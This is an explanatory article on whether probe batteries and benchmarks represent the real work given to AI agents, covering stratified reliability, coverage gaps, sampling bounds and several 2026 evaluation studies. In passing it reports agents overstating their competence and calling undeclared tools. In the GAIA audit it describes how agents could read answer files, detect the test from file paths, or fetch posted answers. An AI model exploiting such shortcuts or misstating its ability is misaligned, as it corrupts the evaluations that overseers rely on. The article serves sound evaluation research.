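# Probe Batteries for AI Agents: Do the Test Tasks Represent the Real Ones?

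## What is a probe battery, and what is it used to decide?

A probe battery is a set of test tasks with checkable results that people give an AI agent to decide whether to trust it with a kind of work. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it call tools, work through a job in many steps and, increasingly, pass parts of it to other agents. The idea of a battery comes from psychology, where an examiner gives a group of tests and interprets the scores together.

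A hand-off between agents shows why a probe battery is needed. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, gives the example of a planning agent that is putting together a contract review. In a registry, it finds another agent that advertises exactly the skill it needs, and asks that agent to summarise the indemnification clauses, which set out which party pays for which losses. The second agent runs on a smaller, cheaper model that writes fluent legal prose but loses track of who indemnifies whom. Its summary is clean and well organised but wrong, and the planner puts it into the review because nothing crashed or timed out.

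The planner had only an advertisement to go on. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard through which agents find and call one another, calls this advertisement an "agent card". *We Have All the Cards* (2026) describes the card as a machine-readable file that the agent's server publishes at a predictable web address. The provider may sign the card cryptographically, which lets a caller verify where it came from and that nobody has altered it, but not that its claims are accurate. Mittal compared A2A cards with the tool descriptions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), another common standard, and with ordinary function calling. All three tell a caller how to invoke a skill, but none has a field for how often the result is right, which inputs reduce accuracy, what evidence supports the claim or when the claim goes out of date. A careful agent and a careless one can therefore publish the same card.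 Asking the agent how good it is won't help much either, because language models are poor judges of their own competence and the provider benefits from overstating the agent's ability.

The planner could instead send the agent a clause that it already understands and compare the answer with what it knows. This is a different kind of evidence because it comes from what the agent did. One right answer is weak evidence, though. In Mittal's simulation, good providers are right 92% of the time and poor ones 55%, so a single test would pass a poor provider more often than not. Ten tests with a pass mark of eight would pass a good provider about 96% of the time and a poor one about 10%. That calculation assumes that the ten tests are independent draws from the same work as the real tasks, and most of the difficulty with probe batteries comes from that assumption.

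### The terms

A *probe* is one test task together with a *checker* for the result, which can be a program, a reference answer, or a human or model judge. If the task is to summarize an indemnification clause, the checker might be a lawyer's list of who covers whom, for what and up to what limit, plus a judge who compares the summary with the list. Checkers are easy to get wrong. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which builds probes to diagnose why agents fail, requires the instructions, the environment and the checker to agree. Before it admits a probe, a reference solution has to pass, doing nothing has to fail, and a separate agent looks for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked solutions. The do-nothing test catches errors such as a checker that looks only for false statements and so passes an empty summary.

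A *probe battery* is a set of probes whose results together support a claim about what an agent can do. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) formally defines a battery as a set of tasks with a scoring rule, limits on the resources the agent may use, and fixed weights for averaging the task scores. The weights matter because different weights can produce quite different overall scores from the same results.

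The *task space* is everything the agent might have to do in a domain. For contracts, that includes redrafting, comparing a draft with a template and spotting a missing clause. A *region* is a part of the space that people treat as one kind of work, such as "summarise the indemnification clauses". Some tasks in a region are much harder than others, and for different reasons, so it helps to divide the region into *strata*, each holding tasks that are hard in the same way. One stratum might hold short clauses in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. Another might hold mutual promises with caps and exceptions, and a third might hold clauses whose key terms are defined forty pages away. The *target distribution* is how often tasks from each stratum occur in the work this planner will actually hand over.

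*Coverage* is the extent to which every stratum has at least some probes. *Representativeness* is the extent to which the battery, after any weighting, matches the target distribution. People often run the two together, so a worked case may help. If stratum *s* makes up a share *w*ₛ of the real work and the agent succeeds on a fraction *p*ₛ of it, the agent's reliability on that work is

R = Σ *w*ₛ *p*ₛ

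Suppose the planner's clauses are 70% short, 20% mutual and 10% scattered, and the agent gets 95%, 70% and 40% of them right. Then R is 0.665 + 0.14 + 0.04, or 84.5%. A battery with ten probes from each stratum has complete coverage, but its raw average will be near 68% because it counts the strata equally, which doesn't match the planner's workload. Weighting the same results 7:2:1 gives 84.5%. Weighting can't correct for a stratum that has no probes, which is called a *coverage gap*, because there is no result to weight.

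*Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a "probe set" of 48 items to profile models before giving them work. Its builders drew 240 candidate questions from six benchmarks, sorted them into four domains and four levels of difficulty, and took three from each of the sixteen cells. They also threw out any item that a weaker reference model passed and a stronger one failed. This is a sensible way to tell strong models from weak ones with few items. But the equal count per cell is a design choice, so it doesn't show how often such questions come up in anyone's work.

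None of this vocabulary is settled, and "probe battery" is especially loose. At NIST, the US standards institute, a probe is a rubric for judging an agent's citations, for instance whether the source supports the claim. In *Language acquisition* (2023), the 96 "linguistic probes" are sets of sentence pairs, and a model scores when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Both kinds test what a model does with an input. Interpretability researchers instead use "probe" to mean a small statistical model that they train on a network's internal activations to find out what the network encodes. For example, *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses a regression that predicts each token's probability from the model's hidden states. The planner can't use this kind of probe without access to the model's internals, but can use test tasks, which require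 only an agent that will take a task and return a result.

### What people infer from a pass

Mittal's case for testing is economic. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof showed that when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't, buyers offer a price for average quality. Sellers of good products then leave, average quality drops, and the market is increasingly left with the worst goods, the "lemons". Mittal argues that a registry of agents has the same structure. Callers can see whether a skill is listed but not how reliable it is, so a provider that spends money on reliability earns no more than one that only claims it.

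Mittal's proposed remedy, a "trust layer" on top of the existing protocols, includes screening. Before entrusting an agent with the real contract, a caller can send it a *challenge*, a task whose answer the caller already knows, or rely on an *attestation*, a signed statement by an independent party that has tested the agent. Let *g* be what an unreliable provider gains by being taken for a reliable one, and *c* the extra cost it bears to get through the screening. Mittal proves that if reliable providers can pass for free, the two types separate exactly when *c* > *g*. The caller can then infer from a passed challenge that the provider is probably reliable.

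The proof assumes that faking competence on a challenge costs more than having it, but whether it does depends on the probes. If every challenge were a two-line clause, the cheap agent would pass as easily as the good one, so *c* would fall to zero and passing would not distinguish between them. Mittal says the paper contains no measurements of a live network. The simulation queries no language model, and Mittal chose its reliability values.

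Good challenges take a lot of work to design, so it makes sense to share them. MLCommons (2026), an industry body that develops benchmarks, thinks that trust in agents will require testing across thousands of different tasks, and that reasonable coverage would take immense effort. With attestation, one party does the testing and many callers use the result. Mittal wants the attester to act as a notary by running a public benchmark with a stated random seed and publishing the signed transcript in a log that nobody can rewrite, so that anyone can re-run the test. A caller can then infer that the agent got a particular score on those tasks, but not that the agent is good in general.

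Mittal concedes that such a log "catches fabrication but not subtle bias in test selection". An attester could honestly run two hundred short clauses, publish every transcript and have every re-run confirm the score, and still have tested only short clauses. *AgentDID* (2026), a scheme for giving agents verifiable identities, includes a sample credential with the same problem. It records an overall score of 0.785 on a benchmark called AgentBench, with separate scores for planning, web shopping, operating-system tasks and lateral thinking. A cryptographic hash fixes which dataset the tester used, so nobody can swap it afterwards, but the credential contains nothing about indemnities. *Skillsets on the Chain* (2026) has a similar weakness if submitters declare their own test sets, because its checking agent runs a submitted model over the "declared test set".

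In Mittal's one further defence, callers compare an attester's predictions with their own results and stop believing attesters whose predictions are too optimistic. This would eventually catch biased selection, but only where the caller finds out that a result was wrong. With a contract summary, that may not happen until the first dispute.

Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026) draw a much broader conclusion from much less evidence in *TessIndex*, which proposes a registry that keeps its identity and verification records on a blockchain. An agent's creator declares what the agent can do and picks "predicates", standard rules for checking a given type of proof. The agent then performs an example task inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the hardware that can provide evidence of how the code ran. A group of verifiers checks the resulting receipts against the predicates, and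 if they agree, the agent receives Verified status. The designers say this status means the agent can produce verifiable outputs for its whole "declared task class".

The cryptography shows that the run took place as recorded, but one task is too small a sample to establish how reliable the agent is. On tasks where the predicate can recognise a right answer, an agent that is right 55% of the time would earn the badge on its first attempt more often than not. Goenka and colleagues' system also checks each paid task before it releases the money, and it collects success rates as the agent works. Those later checks are very useful where correctness is easy to recognise, as when an agent has to buy an item. To check that a contract summary is faithful, a predicate would need something like the lawyer's list for every contract. Goenka and colleagues leave empirical evaluation of the system to future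 work.

Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) introduces AgentTrust, an open-source tool with a more modest aim. It tests whether an agent keeps to the job that its card describes. The tool reads the card and generates three types of probe. For an agent that looks up current weather, an in-scope probe is "What's the weather in Paris?" An out-of-scope probe is a request to schedule a meeting, which the agent should refuse. A near-miss probe is a question about how much snow Boston got last winter, which uses weather words but falls outside the declared skill because it calls for historical data. For the contract summariser, a near miss might be a request to say whether an indemnity is enforceable.

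A language model rates each reply for compliance on a scale from 0 to 1. Where the agent's internals are visible, the checker can also lower the rating based on a trace of the agent's tool calls. Using a declared tool on an out-of-scope request halves the score for that probe, and using an undeclared tool on any probe reduces the agent's whole trust score to zero. The trace exposes cases where an agent declines a request after calling undeclared tools, which the text of the reply wouldn't show. Red Hat found that violations cluster at the near misses, so those probes are the most useful.

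If an agent passes, AgentTrust's user may infer that it stays within its declared scope, at least in single-turn exchanges. A pass does not show that the agent's answers are correct, because an agent could call the right tool, misreport the temperature and still count as compliant. Red Hat also warns that the judging model may share the failings of the agent under test. Because the probes come from the card, the provider sets the boundaries of the test.

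### How much better informed delegation could do

Other schemes use batteries to choose among agents. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) runs every candidate on the same fixed set of probes and, when a subtask arrives, gives the most weight to results on the probes closest to it in meaning. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) infers an agent's capability levels from annotated benchmark items, asks experts which capabilities a job needs, and matches the agent's levels to those needs.

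In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate how much such knowledge might help. They tested eleven models, as they stood in April 2026, on three existing benchmarks, GAIA (questions for a general assistant that uses tools), τ-bench (customer-service dialogues under a company's policy) and BFCL (multi-turn function calling). They used a fifth of the tasks to profile each model on seven skills. On the remaining tasks, each model could delegate to its peers but knew only their names. The researchers then calculated what the results would have been if every task had gone to the peer with the highest profiled pass rate on the task's main skill, and that peer had succeeded at that rate.

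| Benchmark | Measured success | With perfect delegation | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 40.7% | 67.5% | 27 |
| τ-bench | 69.5% | 84.8% | 15 |
| BFCL | 53.6% | 84.9% | 31 |

Perfect delegation would do 15 to 31 points better than the delegation Gao and colleagues measured. This projection assumes that peers lose nothing when they see only a short description of the subtask, and that coordination adds no overhead. In the harshest case they tried, with peers reaching 70% of their profiled rate, the gap falls to between 6.4 and 19 points. A good part of the gap comes from weak models handing work to strong ones. MiniMax-M2.5 could go from 17% to 80% on GAIA, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, already at 93%, had almost nothing to gain. To capture that part, a planner would mostly need to know which peer is best overall, and a much cruder test could identify it.

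When models could look up their peers' profiles on demand, the share of delegations that went to the peer with the best profile rose from 14.2% to 29.5%, but average task success did not change. The researchers think one likely reason is that the models seldom delegated, and hardly ever did so on τ-bench.

The projection also assumes that new tasks resemble the profiled ones. Gao and colleagues point out that their "long-input handling" skill covers both a 10,000-token PDF and a 200,000-token one. In its profile, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 12 of 22 such tasks. A planner with a very long contract can't tell from that number whether the passes came from similar documents.

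## How can an agent pass every probe and still fail real tasks in the same region?

An agent can earn its passes honestly and still fail at the job, because the battery and the job may mix easy and hard tasks in different proportions. Let *q*ₛ be the share of the battery's probes that come from stratum *s*. As before, *w*ₛ is the stratum's share of the real work and *p*ₛ is the agent's success rate on it. Over many runs, the battery's raw score settles at

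B = Σ *q*ₛ *p*ₛ

The agent's reliability on the real work, R, is the same sum with *w*ₛ in place of *q*ₛ, so the difference comes entirely from the shares:

B − R = Σ (*q*ₛ − *w*ₛ) *p*ₛ

Each set of shares adds up to one, so the gap would be zero for any mix if the agent did equally well in every stratum. The score is too high when the battery has too many probes from the strata where the agent does better.

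Suppose a law firm wants an agent to summarize indemnification clauses, and the firm's contracts are messier than those in the earlier example. The firm tests the agent on a ready-made battery that has short clauses and a few mutual ones, but none whose key terms are scattered through the contract.

| Stratum | Agent's success rate | Share of probes | Share of the firm's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short clauses | 98% | 90% | 30% |
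| Mutual clauses | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Scattered clauses | 20% | 0% | 30% |

The battery's score is 0.882 + 0.060 + 0, or 94%. On the firm's own work, the sum is 0.294 + 0.240 + 0.060, or 59%. Every checker in this example works, and the agent has never seen the probes before.

### More probes, or better weights

Running more probes in the same mix would not correct the firm's score. With 100 probes, the score would be about 94%, with a 95% margin of error of 4.6 points either way. With 10,000 probes, the margin would shrink to about half a point, but the score would still be 35 points too high, because a larger sample from the same mix only gives a better estimate of B.

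Reweighting works better, at least for strata the battery contains. With the firm's own shares as weights, short clauses contribute 0.294 and mutual clauses 0.240, for a total of 0.534. The scattered clauses, the remaining 30% of the work, are a coverage gap. R would be 53% if the agent failed all of them and 83% if it passed them all. The battery can't narrow that range, whose width is always the share of the work in untested strata.

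Dividing 0.534 by the 70% of the work that the battery covers gives 76%, which is the correct figure for the covered part. Applying it to the whole job assumes that the agent handles scattered clauses as well as it handles the rest on average, and here it does far worse.

The range from 53% to 83% is still too narrow, because it assumes the success rates on short and mutual clauses are known exactly. Out of 100 probes, only ten would be mutual clauses, and those ten now carry 40% of the weight. This raises the margin of error on the covered part from under 5 points to about 12, so the range is more like 41% to 96%. The firm also has to know that scattered clauses exist and roughly how common they are, which it can't learn from the battery.

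*Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) compares agent workflows on a benchmark, then gives some types of task more weight and checks whether the top workflow still leads. This can reveal a lead that depends on one kind of task, but the paper limits its claim to task types that the benchmark represents, "not absent tasks".

The mix of test tasks can also change which system ranks first. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) compares methods of finding the right skill for an agent to load, and 774 of its 1,235 test queries are of a type called "source-role". RRF ranked first when the researchers gave those queries no weight, and BGE reranking ranked first when they gave them half the weight or more, though the methods' predictions stayed the same. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists the task sample and the difficulty mix among the things that alter agent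 rankings and deployment decisions. It recommends checking whether an apparent difference between agents is really an interaction between particular agents and particular tasks.

### What twenty passes out of twenty can support

Sampling error is a separate problem, and a simpler one. An agent with a true success rate of *p* passes *n* independent probes in a row with probability *pⁿ*. If that probability is below 5%, a clean run would have been a surprise, so a tester can reject that value of *p*. The lowest value that survives is the 95% lower bound:

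*p*_low = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Passes out of as many probes | 95% lower bound on success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 300 | 99% |

Doctors have a shortcut for the same calculation. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explain in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that if a surgeon has had no complications in *n* operations, and *n* is more than 30, the true complication rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. For 100 operations that is 3%, which matches the 97% in the table.

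The bound applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the probes. If the law firm draws twenty probes at random from the ready-made mix, the agent passes them all about 30% of the time, since 0.942²⁰ is 0.30. The firm would then conclude that the agent is right at least 86% of the time, when the true figure for its work is 59%. If the firm instead drew twenty clauses at random from its own contracts, the agent would pass them all about three times in 100,000. The formula limits the risk of such a mistake to 5% only if the firm draws the probes at random from its own work.

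Engineers who test protection systems, which have to act correctly when a dangerous condition arises, face the same difficulty. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo say that a realistic test must include each class of cases in proportion to its frequency in operation. The proportions in testing often differ from those in operation, so Bishop and Povyakalo derive a way to estimate the confidence bound on the probability of failure per demand when this happens.

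Error bars on AI benchmarks don't usually address this. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the broader population of similar questions. Error bars for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for chance in which questions the benchmark includes. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The distinction is useful, but R is a third quantity, because if a benchmark consists of short clauses, the population of similar questions does too.

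*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examines a related assumption, that the tasks in a benchmark are independent draws from one distribution. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, takes its tasks from a fixed set of code repositories. The researchers recalculated its leaderboards in two ways, by resampling tasks from the whole pool and by resampling within each repository. The choice of method didn't affect the rankings much. The size of the leading group changed by at most one model, and adjustments to scores by at most 0.27 percentage points. But both methods redraw tasks already in the benchmark, so neither can detect a kind of work that its builders left out.

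Some testers don't sample randomly even from the benchmark. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) compares systems that choose a model for each job, and for two of its four benchmarks it uses the first tasks in file order. This selection is easy to reproduce, but the paper acknowledges that its results hold for those tasks and do not support conclusions about the full benchmarks.

### Why batteries lean easy

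A battery can end up with 90% short clauses and no scattered ones without anyone intending it. A lawyer can find a short clause and write a reference summary in a few minutes. For a clause that depends on definitions forty pages away, the lawyer has to read much of the contract, and so can write far fewer such probes in the same time. If the builder sets a target number of probes and a deadline, most of the probes will use short clauses.

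Easy tasks are also easier to check. Two lawyers will probably agree on who covers whom in a two-line clause. A heavily qualified clause may have several acceptable summaries, and it is hard to write a checker that recognises all of them. GAIA, the general-assistant benchmark in Gao and colleagues' delegation experiment, grades by exact match with a reference answer, after allowing for differences in format. This makes grading strict and easy, but it limits the benchmark to tasks whose answers are short enough to match.

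Quality filters can then remove many of the remaining hard tasks. A careful builder rightly drops probes that experts disagree on, that have ambiguous instructions or whose reference solution fails. But a task with many conditions gives its author more chances to make a mistake, so these filters tend to remove more of the complex tasks.

A case from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found wrong reference answers or ambiguous instructions in the other 24. Accuracy was markedly higher on the 26. Most of that rise may have occurred because faulty checkers had been marking right answers wrong. But accuracy would also rise if complicated tasks were more likely to contain errors and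 therefore to be removed. Comparing average scores can't separate the two explanations.

Builders can also make a battery harder than anyone's daily work by dropping tasks that every model passes, which they do to tell the best models apart. The raw score then understates R. The formula covers both cases, but a caller who doesn't know how the builder chose the probes can't tell which one applies.

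### Regions drawn too coarsely

The law firm had named its strata, but more often a tester reports one score for a region such as "coding", and readers can't see the mix of tasks behind it. *CADMAS-CTX* (Qiao, 2026) gives a simple example using two models from 2024 and 200 short programming problems, which Qiao sorted by length and structure before the run.

| Model | Short, self-contained (112 tasks) | Longer, with dependencies (88 tasks) | All 200 |
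|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 38.0% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.5% | 56.5% | 75% |

On a battery of short problems, both models would do very well and score almost the same, but one of them fails more than 60% of the longer problems. Even a battery with the full mix would mislead someone who works only on long problems, because the 75% score on the mix is well above the 56.5% that the better model achieves on long ones.

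Qiao also concludes that a single coding score would make the models look about equal and lead an orchestrator to choose between them arbitrarily. The bucket results don't really support that. Their task-weighted averages are the 68% and 75% in the last column, while Qiao's text gives 65% to 72%. An orchestrator with only those scores would always pick Claude, which would lose it less than two points on the short problems. The overstated reliability is a more serious problem than the choice between models.

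CADMAS-CTX, the system that Qiao proposes, keeps a separate record for each agent, skill and *context bucket*. A bucket is a coarse stratum that combines three levels of difficulty, whether the steps depend on one another, and whether the task needs tools, which makes twelve in all. For each bucket the system keeps two running counts, α for successes and β for failures. The estimated success rate is μ = α/(α + β), and the estimate has a variance *u* that shrinks as results come in. The system ranks agents by

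score = μ − 0.5 √*u*

so an agent with two lucky passes ranks below one with a slightly lower rate and a long record. An agent hands a subtask to a peer only if the peer's score is higher than its own by more than 0.05.

When a bucket has no results, CADMAS-CTX starts from the agent's own claim about its ability and can borrow the equivalent of a few results from a neighbouring bucket. The resulting estimate is a guess, and a penalty for uncertainty makes the system cautious about acting on it. In a simulation with an untried bucket, an otherwise identical system without the penalty sent 13.6% of the tasks to the wrong agent, compared with none for CADMAS-CTX.

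Qiao also tried the system on SWE-bench Lite, 300 issues from the coding benchmark, with one agent suited to local edits and another to working across a whole repository. With one score per agent, the two agents resolved 32.1% of the isolated issues but only 8.4% of those with chained dependencies, because the system also assigned the chained issues to the local editor based on its good record on isolated ones. With separate buckets and the penalty, they resolved 33.5% of the isolated issues and 24.8% of the chained ones. Nearly all of the improvement came from no longer treating success on one kind of issue as evidence about the other.

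Dividing a coarse region into smaller buckets can expose hidden failures, but it leaves fewer results in each bucket. If an agent passes all 200 probes in a region, the lower bound on its success rate there is 98.5%. Split evenly across twelve buckets, those probes give about seventeen results each, and the lower bound for each bucket is only 84%. Qiao reports this effect on GAIA, where moving from three buckets to twelve lowered accuracy from 44.2% to 39.5%, not far above the 38.1% from using one score per agent. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the GAIA figures call for caution because, with the number of tasks Qiao gives for each difficulty level, the overall accuracy would require more than 100% success on the middle level.

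Buckets also help only if somebody can assign a task to the right one before the agent starts. On SWE-bench Lite, Qiao's automatic labels were right for 85% of a hand-checked sample. When Qiao added errors until only half the labels were right, the team resolved 21.8% of issues, slightly fewer than the 22.3% it resolved without buckets.

Human judgements of difficulty may not give the right strata either. NIST estimated how hard each GPQA-Diamond question was for 22 models, and the estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. Subject had a more visible effect, with chemistry questions harder for the models than physics or biology questions. A tester who divided the benchmark by labelled difficulty would therefore mix questions that are easy for the models with hard ones in the same stratum.

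Even the wording of a request can form a hidden stratum. Probe authors tend to write complete, careful instructions, while real users type fragments. Rabanser and colleagues had a model rewrite each task in five casual versions, with typos and abbreviations but the same information. The same team reports in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* that each of 15 agents kept between 76% and 96% of its original accuracy after the rewriting. Most of the best models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, where an agent can take only a limited set of actions. Several models lost much more on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead to a quite different web search.

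### Passes that mislead for other reasons

In all the cases so far, the probes measure the agent's success in each stratum correctly and the fault lies in the mix. A battery can also measure a stratum wrongly. If the probes overstate the agent's success in stratum *s* by *e*ₛ, the total gap becomes

Σ (*q*ₛ − *w*ₛ) *p*ₛ + Σ *q*ₛ *e*ₛ

Matching the battery to the real work removes the first sum but not the second. The remaining error has four common sources, and each needs its own remedy.

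An agent may have *memorised the probe*. If its underlying model saw the task and the answer in training, a pass shows that the agent can recall that answer, but it will have no memorised answer for a real task of the same difficulty. The risk is highest with public probes. A tester can check for memorisation by changing the names and numbers in a probe and seeing whether success drops. Rabanser and colleagues go further and recommend benchmarks that generate new variants from a template instead of reusing a fixed list.

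A *shortcut* is a way to get the right result during the test that the agent won't have on the job. The Princeton team found several when it audited the software that ran its GAIA tests. The correct answer to each task was in a file that the agent could open. The paths of attached files contained the benchmark's name, which revealed that this was a test. In many cases, an agent with web access went straight to a site that hosted a copy of the answers. The team removed the answers from the files, disguised the paths and blocked the known copies before it produced its final results. New probes alone wouldn't have fixed the problem of answers in accessible files, because the software would have stored the new answers in the same place.

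A *faulty checker* can reject right answers or accept wrong ones, but only the second error produces a misleading pass. Suppose a checker accepts a quarter of the wrong summaries. An agent that is right on 98% of short clauses will score 98.5%, barely above its true rate. On scattered clauses, where it is right 20% of the time, it will score 40%. A lenient checker therefore inflates the score most where the agent is weakest. The errors in τ-bench seem on balance to have lowered scores, since scores rose once the faulty tasks were removed. They also made agents look overconfident, because agents that were sure of a correct answer were marked wrong when the answer key was wrong.

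The last cause is *one lucky run*. The same agent can pass a probe today and fail it tomorrow. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, the newest from spring 2026, five times on each task in GAIA and the cleaned τ-bench. They turned off random sampling in the models that allow it, and outcomes still varied. For each task they computed

consistency = (2*p̂* − 1)²

where *p̂* is the fraction of runs that succeeded. The result is 1 if all runs end the same way and 0 if they split evenly, and a task with four passes and one failure scores 0.36.

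In Princeton's published results, average consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, an average of 0.87 means that 14% to 20% of the tasks had mixed outcomes, and an average of 0.55 means that 47% to 70% did. High consistency doesn't prove that an agent is good, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent in the tracker has an accuracy of 16.7% and a consistency of 0.80.

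How much luck matters depends on what the tester claims. Over a few hundred probes, luck largely cancels out, so running each probe once gives a fair estimate of the average. With one probe per stratum, or one example task as in Goenka and colleagues' registry, luck can decide the result. Luck also matters if the tester reports the best of several attempts. An agent that succeeds on a task 80% of the time will almost always pass at least one of five attempts (measured by pass@k), but will pass all five only 33% of the time (measured by pass^k). Pass^k is the relevant measure for a caller who needs the job done right every time.

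Repeated runs also help to show whether a middling score comes from luck or from hidden strata. NIST compared two sets of questions, word problems about simple tables and questions about whether an argument was logically valid. A group of models averaged about 83% on each. On the table problems, results varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. The table problems that models failed may therefore have something in common that marks a hidden stratum, and it would be worth looking for it. On the logic problems, more of the variation came from inconsistent results on the same question, so dividing them more finely would help less.

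A coverage gap would do less harm if the agent could recognise the tasks it would fail and hand them back. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent, after every task, how confident it was in the result. They calculated how often an agent was more confident in a task it had passed than in one it had failed, which would be 50% if its confidence were uninformative. The figure ranges from 54% to 75% across the 15 agents. Newer models estimate their overall success rate better than older ones, but on GAIA they are hardly better at telling which tasks they failed.

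## What happens to scores when a battery is widened within one region?

If a battery covers only the easier part of a region, an agent's score should fall when someone adds tasks from the rest. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, tested customer-service agents on an entirely new set of tasks that used the tools and policies of an existing benchmark. Scores were lower than on the original tasks in 31 of 33 comparisons. The new tasks were more varied, but they were also longer and deliberately confusing, so the drop could have more than one cause.

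The benchmark was *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench. It added a telecom help desk where customers have their own tools, so the agent has to guide the customer's actions as well as take its own. A language model plays the customer. The checker compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state that a reference list of tool calls would produce, so the agent can reach that state by any route.

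### Building tasks backwards

People who write benchmark tasks usually invent a customer with a problem and then work out which tools solve it. The variety of tool use then depends on which stories they think of. The 50 airline tasks in τ²-Bench, for example, have only 30 different reference sequences of tool calls. Keren and colleagues' method, TASTE, starts with the sequences and writes the stories afterwards.

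First, TASTE samples tool sequences from a simple statistical model that picks each tool on the basis of the two before it. The model keeps two sets of counts. One records which tools followed which in sequences that a language model judged plausible, and the other records the steps that the judge objected to. The probability of choosing tool *t* next is

P(*t*) ∝ (*S*⁺(*t*) / *S*⁻(*t*))^*T*

where *S*⁺ and *S*⁻ are the smoothed frequencies with which *t* followed the same two tools in the two sets of counts, and *T* is an exponent that declines from 3 towards 1 during training. Modifying a reservation just after cancelling it becomes unlikely, for example, because *S*⁻ is high for that step. After 3,000 rounds of sampling, judging and updating, the judge accepted 86.7% of the airline sequences. It accepted 6.7% when the sampler picked tools at random, and 16.7% when the model had only the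 original tasks to go on.

TASTE then draws 2,000 sequences and groups similar ones with K-medoids, which uses one of each group's own sequences as its centre. The centres become the new tasks, 50 for airline and 114 each for retail and telecom, as in the original. The distance between two sequences is a weighted edit distance, the smallest total weight of changes that turns one into the other. Adding or removing a tool adds 1. Swapping a tool for one that does a similar job, such as replacing a direct-flight search with a one-stop search, adds 0.33. Other swaps add 0.66 if both tools only read data or both change it, and 1 if one only reads data and the other changes it.

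In the last stage, language models turn each sequence into a *base task* by inventing a customer, instructions for playing that customer, and the necessary database records. A verifier agent then tries to solve the task using a shuffled list of the correct calls, with some arguments blanked out. If it fails, TASTE repairs or replaces the task. Keren and colleagues tested the verifier on original tasks that an earlier review had either left unchanged or corrected. Of the tasks it accepted, all the airline ones and 97% of the retail ones were valid, but it rejected up to a quarter of the valid tasks.

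Base tasks are deliberately clear. TASTE makes them harder in a final step called *evolution*, which leaves the reference calls unchanged. In one airline task with ten calls, the base customer gives both reservation numbers and asks for each step in turn. The evolved customer withholds the numbers, has a second, very similar booking, insists on paying with a card that isn't on file, and demands $150 in compensation rather than the base customer's $50.

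### How far the scores fell

Keren and colleagues ran six models, the newest from February 2026, with one or two models playing the customer. The table shows each pair's success rate in a single attempt, on a corrected version of the original tasks and on the new ones.

| Agent | Customer | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.72 → 0.34 | 0.88 → 0.44 | 0.90 → 0.55 |
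| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.58 → 0.21 | 0.79 → 0.36 | 0.35 → 0.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.57 → 0.49 | 0.92 → 0.59 | 0.55 → 0.44 |
| Qwen-32B | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.50 → 0.13 | 0.48 → 0.27 | 0.40 → 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.49 → 0.41 | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.53 → 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.72 → 0.64 | 0.67 → 0.54 | 0.81 → 0.72 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 → 0.56 | 0.87 → 0.55 | 0.94 → 0.61 |
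| Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-5.2 | 0.66 → 0.36 | 0.60 → 0.50 | 0.46 → 0.33 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 0.58 → 0.34 | 0.69 → 0.61 | 0.62 → 0.47 |
| Qwen-32B | GPT-5.2 | 0.36 → 0.10 | 0.56 → 0.39 | 0.28 → 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | GPT-5.2 | 0.48 → 0.36 | 0.67 → 0.54 | 0.80 → 0.61 |

The paper's headline result is that Gemini-3-Flash fell from 0.82–0.94 to 0.28–0.61. The drop is large however it is counted, but the two ranges aren't directly comparable because the 0.28 is the airline pass^3 score (three successes out of three), which was 0.68 on the original tasks. On single attempts, scores fell from 0.82–0.94 to 0.44–0.61. These single-attempt ranges leave out the airline result with Gemini-3-Flash as the customer, which started lower and fell to 0.34.

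On the original airline tasks, Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied at 0.72 with the same simulated customer. On the new ones, Claude scored 0.64 and Gemini 0.34, so anyone choosing between them by their original scores would have missed a big difference. Some of that difference may be because Gemini models wrote, checked and hardened the new tasks. Scores also depend on which model plays the customer. On the new airline tasks, GPT-5.2 beat Gemini-3-Flash by 0.49 to 0.34 when Gemini played the customer, but lost by 0.34 to 0.56 when GPT-5.2 did.

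### Was it the variety?

Keren and colleagues measure coverage by how varied the reference sequences are. The airline figures show the largest gains.

| Measure, airline tasks | Original | New |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of tool calls | 2.84 | 11.36 |
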